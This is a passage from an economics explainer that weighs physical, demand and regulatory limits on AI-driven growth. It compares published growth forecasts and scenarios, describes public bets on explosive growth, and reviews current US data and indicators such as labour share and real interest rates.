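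Demand could limit growth, because people might have the money to buy more but not want much more. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that Jay Leno owns far more cars than he has time to drive. Limited time is a good reason to expect the value of extra goods to fall, but a weaker reason to expect a limit on total output, because governments and companies can use almost unlimited resources for research, defence or space travel. Restrepo mentions fusion energy and protection against asteroids as possible uses of computing power.

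### Regulation and institutions

Laws can restrict other inputs as well as requiring people for certain jobs, which would bring back the labour limit. The seabed of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the world's reserves on land. According to Binder, the main obstacle to mining it is that the International Seabed Authority has not finished writing the rules.

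Approval procedures affect research too. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of scientists who can automate reading papers but still have to wait for an ethics board to approve their work. A slow permit for a factory does less damage than slow construction, since few machines sit idle during the wait. But if the economy doubled every 18 months, a firm facing a five-year approval process would have to apply when the economy was a tenth of the size it would be on approval.

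Erdil and Besiroglu expect competition between countries to weaken such restrictions. The arithmetic supports this if even one fairly small country allows full automation. If a country started with 1 percent of world output and grew by 25 percent a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would produce half of world output after about 24 years. However, it would probably need imported chips, machines and minerals, and other governments could refuse to sell them. Regulation could therefore delay explosive growth for a long time if the main suppliers cooperated in withholding these goods, but for much less time if they didn't.

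Institutions also affect how much an economy produces with the machines it has. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that when people move from poor countries to the United States, their wages immediately close more than 40 percent of the gap with Americans' wages. The same worker produces far more in a different setting, and the same could be true of robots. Automated economies with poor institutions might therefore grow much more slowly than engineering data suggest.

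### How many doublings each limit allows

The table assumes that the use of each input grows in proportion to output. In an economy shifting towards heavy industry, the use of energy and metals might grow faster than output at first.

| Limit | Effect | Doublings left | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Slows growth while other energy replaces it | 1 | 3 |
| Natural gas | Slows growth while other energy replaces it | 3 | 8 |
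| Copper | Raises costs until aluminium replaces it | 3 | 8 |
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | Caps solar energy from land | 6 | 15 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 0.7°C | Makes further energy use harmful | 6–7 | 18 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | Caps solar energy on Earth | 13 | 35 |
| Computing at today's efficiency, using all that sunlight | Caps computing power on Earth | 28 | 74 |

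Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year is just under four doublings. Oil, gas and copper are the only inputs in the table that would run short within that time, and all three have substitutes. Physical limits therefore allow a decade or so of explosive growth on Earth, but not a century. Construction time slows each doubling but doesn't limit how many there can be. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for consumer demand or regulation, and either could hold growth back before any physical input ran short.

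## Growth forecasts for the next decade and how to test them

Physical limits allow about ten years of explosive growth, so forecasts for the next decade depend mainly on how much work AI takes over, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it saves them. Published forecasts for the United States range from almost no effect on growth to growth of 30 percent a year or more.

### One formula with different inputs

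In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied four inputs to estimate how much AI would raise US total factor productivity over ten years. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
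|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the tasks' value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu estimates that firms will use AI for 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of the economy's tasks. A 27 percent saving on the labour in those tasks gives a gain of 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel estimate that firms will use AI for 30 percent of tasks, which gives a gain of 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent. No single input differs by more than a factor of three between the two estimates, but the differences multiply.

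In the Solow model with a capital share (α) of 1/3, output per worker would be about 1.0 percent higher on Acemoglu's figures and 10.4 percent higher on Aghion and Bunel's, once firms had added machines in response to the higher productivity. Spread over ten years, these gains would add about 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to growth, respectively.

The formula relies on Hulten's result about small improvements, and it describes a one-off gain. Even if AI did all human work for free, a labour share of 60 percent would limit the TFP gain to 60 percent. The formula can't represent an economy that keeps growing by building more machines, so a low result is not evidence against explosive growth after full automation. The formula is better suited to the next few years, while AI does a small part of the work.

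### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar calculation into a fuller model. The paper was written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive group, 62 percent of workers. It can automate a task or help a worker do it faster, and workers who lose their jobs have to search for new ones. In the model, the elasticity of substitution (σ) across tasks is 0.5, and the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI.

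| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
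| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

### Where 15 percent growth comes from

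Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario because AI takes over work very quickly. AI does about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume this pace, and the model doesn't explain it. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, as well as fast adoption.

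Without robots, the burst of growth would start to fade because AI would run out of cognitive work left to automate. If the same curves continued, AI's share of work would rise by 13 percentage points in 2029 but only 5 in 2032. Faster research adds little by 2030 in this model, though Korinek and colleagues think they have probably underestimated it.

The scenario also requires enormous investment. TFP is only 13 percent higher than it would be without AI, and much of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth about two years of GDP, or roughly $66 trillion, which investors would have to add in three and a half years. By comparison, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion for the whole AI buildout from 2025 to 2032. Even the substantial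 scenario requires about $16 trillion of extra capital by 2030.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the capital stock in their model grows more than five years of ordinary saving would allow. They argue that investors around the world can finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. When they make capital respond a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent, rather than 32 percent, above its no-AI path. With no extra capital, the gain could not exceed the 13 percent rise in total factor productivity. So even if AI advanced as fast as the scenario assumes, growth of 15 percent by 2030 would need far more investment than in the Brookings projection.

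### What US adults expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI. 52 percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, and another 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

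Korinek and colleagues put the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question into their model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 10 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic. The survey asked about AI and job searches, not about growth, so the growth figures depend on the model, including its generous assumption about investment, as well as on public opinion.

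### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing explosively, but they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that they are not making a forecast. They accept that a modified Solow model can produce explosive growth, but argue that in practice five conditions would have to hold together:

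- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The first two conditions look the hardest to meet within a decade. Robots would have to spread, not just software, and the tasks still done by humans would have to stop limiting total output. The past shift of spending towards services that need many workers suggests that the second condition will be hard to meet.

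The cyberattack condition is easier to meet. A steady yearly loss from attacks would mostly lower the level of output, so attacks would have to keep getting worse, or deter firms from using AI, to hold growth down for long. The research condition may not be strictly necessary. Binder's estimate of the self-reproduction rate implies that an economy with capable robots could grow by more than 10 percent a year without further technological improvements. But someone would have to develop those robots first, so research progress still affects how soon growth could speed up.

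Requiring five conditions does not by itself make double-digit growth unlikely. If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 33 percent. At 60 percent each, it would be 8 percent. But the conditions are related, since AI that speeds up research would probably speed up automation too, so all five are more likely to hold than if they were independent.

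Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a large total is not evidence that such growth can't happen.

### Faster forecasts and possible replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. The table compares these forecasts over ten years, assuming 2 percent growth without AI for the first two.

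| Forecast | Growth per year | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 3% | 1.3 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6–4.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 |

The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the phrase doesn't include a doubling time. Three doublings in a decade would require growth of 23 percent a year.

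*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists earlier forecasts, including two from 2023. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8 points. Either increase would keep growth at or below about 5 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that none of the nine objections they considered decisively ruled out explosive growth. Their conclusion covers the whole century, so it is largely compatible with the view of Moll and Imas, who decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

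In a simulation by Epoch AI, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year at 50 to 70 percent. The simulation's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61. At that value, perfectly automating tasks that account for 30 percent of costs would raise output by 73 percent if nothing else expanded, enough for three years of 20 percent growth. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the gain would be only 17 percent, less than one year of such growth. A short burst of double-digit growth before full automation is therefore plausible only if tasks are fairly good substitutes or AI also greatly expands the output of the remaining tasks.

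### Bets on explosive growth

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, who expect faster growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. This excludes recoveries, as Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth does. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

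The fast-growth side staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000, both adjusted for inflation. The bet breaks even if the fast-growth side has a 20 percent chance of winning, though nobody has stated that figure as a forecast. The fast-growth bettors might also want a positive expected return, because a dollar would matter less to them in a much richer economy. Growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be just fast enough for the fast-growth side to win.

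The economist who wrote Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* called this a genuine disagreement and sided with Moll.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett made a similar bet with Ted Sanders about the world economy. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak by January 2043. Sanders staked $4,000 worth of a stock index fund against Barnett's $1,000, again at odds of 4 to 1. The energy condition would let Barnett win even if statisticians struggled to measure the output of an economy full of new products, and a 30 percent jump in energy use would be hard to mistake for ordinary growth.

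Barnett made a second bet, on output alone, with the economist Bryan Caplan. Barnett argues that manufacturers can expand an AI workforce much faster than families can raise children. Caplan answers that bottlenecks, especially political ones, will prevent this, and asks how output could double in a year when building permits take a decade. But Barnett would win with 30 percent growth, which is much less than a doubling.

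### What growth data show now

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 percent. One strong quarter means little, because estimates are revised and growth varies from quarter to quarter. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that growth in 2025 ranged from 0.1 percent in the first quarter to 4 percent in the second.

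Data-centre construction has added surprisingly little to US GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that it had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying stock market boom is included. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of this paid for imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output.

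A year earlier, the same economist had calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1 percent a year without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The newer estimate is better evidence of what the boom has added because the earlier one simply left those categories out, while the newer one allows for imports and for higher interest rates discouraging other investment.

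These effects come from spending on AI, not from using it. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also conclude that the effect has been small and that most of the recent pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of TFP, adjusted for how intensively people and equipment are used, that rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent.

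Weak effects so far don't rule out any of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2027. The table, calculated from their assumptions, shows how many percentage points AI would add directly to TFP growth in each of the following years.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Substantial | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Extreme | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

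US TFP growth normally varies by about a percentage point from year to year. Data for 2028 should therefore show whether something like the extreme scenario is under way, but it would take several more years to distinguish the other two scenarios.

### Signs to watch

Other measures could change before growth does, or help to explain why it changed.

| Measure | Slow growth more likely | Double-digit growth more likely |
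|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Stays near 60% | Falls by several points within two years |
| Human labour behind each unit of AI services | Stays level | Falls quickly |
| World energy use | Keeps growing by a few percent a year | Grows by 10% a year or more |
| Investment | AI spending displaces other investment | Total investment rises far above its usual share of GDP |
| Long-term real interest rates | Stay near recent levels | Rise by several points |

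Labour's share falls by 15 percentage points in the extreme scenario and by 4 in the substantial one, which is nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A rapid fall would be good evidence that machines were taking over work, but not that output was about to explode, because the tasks still done by people could limit growth.

The human labour behind AI services is a more direct measure, but researchers would have to count workers abroad who make chips and other equipment, since the United States imports most of what goes into its data centres.

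Energy use would be most informative about robots and heavy industry. A boom confined to office work could raise output a good deal without much extra energy, so slow growth in energy use would not rule out such a boom.

Investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 percent of US GDP, but Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. In Binder's fastest transitions, people save more than 60 percent of output by the second year. Current investment is better evidence of what technology companies expect, and they could be wrong. The five largest spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these companies risk bankruptcy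 unless expected profits grow to match their spending.

Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, reveal the expectations of a much wider group of investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge higher rates. A standard model expresses this as

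r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 15 percent gives 16 percent.

If investors were less certain, interest rates would rise much less. In the same model, a 20 percent chance that the economy grows by 15 percent a year for a decade, rather than by 2 percent a year, raises the ten-year rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Other causes, such as heavier government borrowing, could easily produce a change of that size.

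Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. The periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than it seems, but they find a similar relationship using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They consider interest rates a clearer signal than share prices, because faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors value those profits less.

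Chow and colleagues predict that fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who thought AI might kill everyone would have little reason to save. High rates would therefore not necessarily mean that investors expected prosperity.
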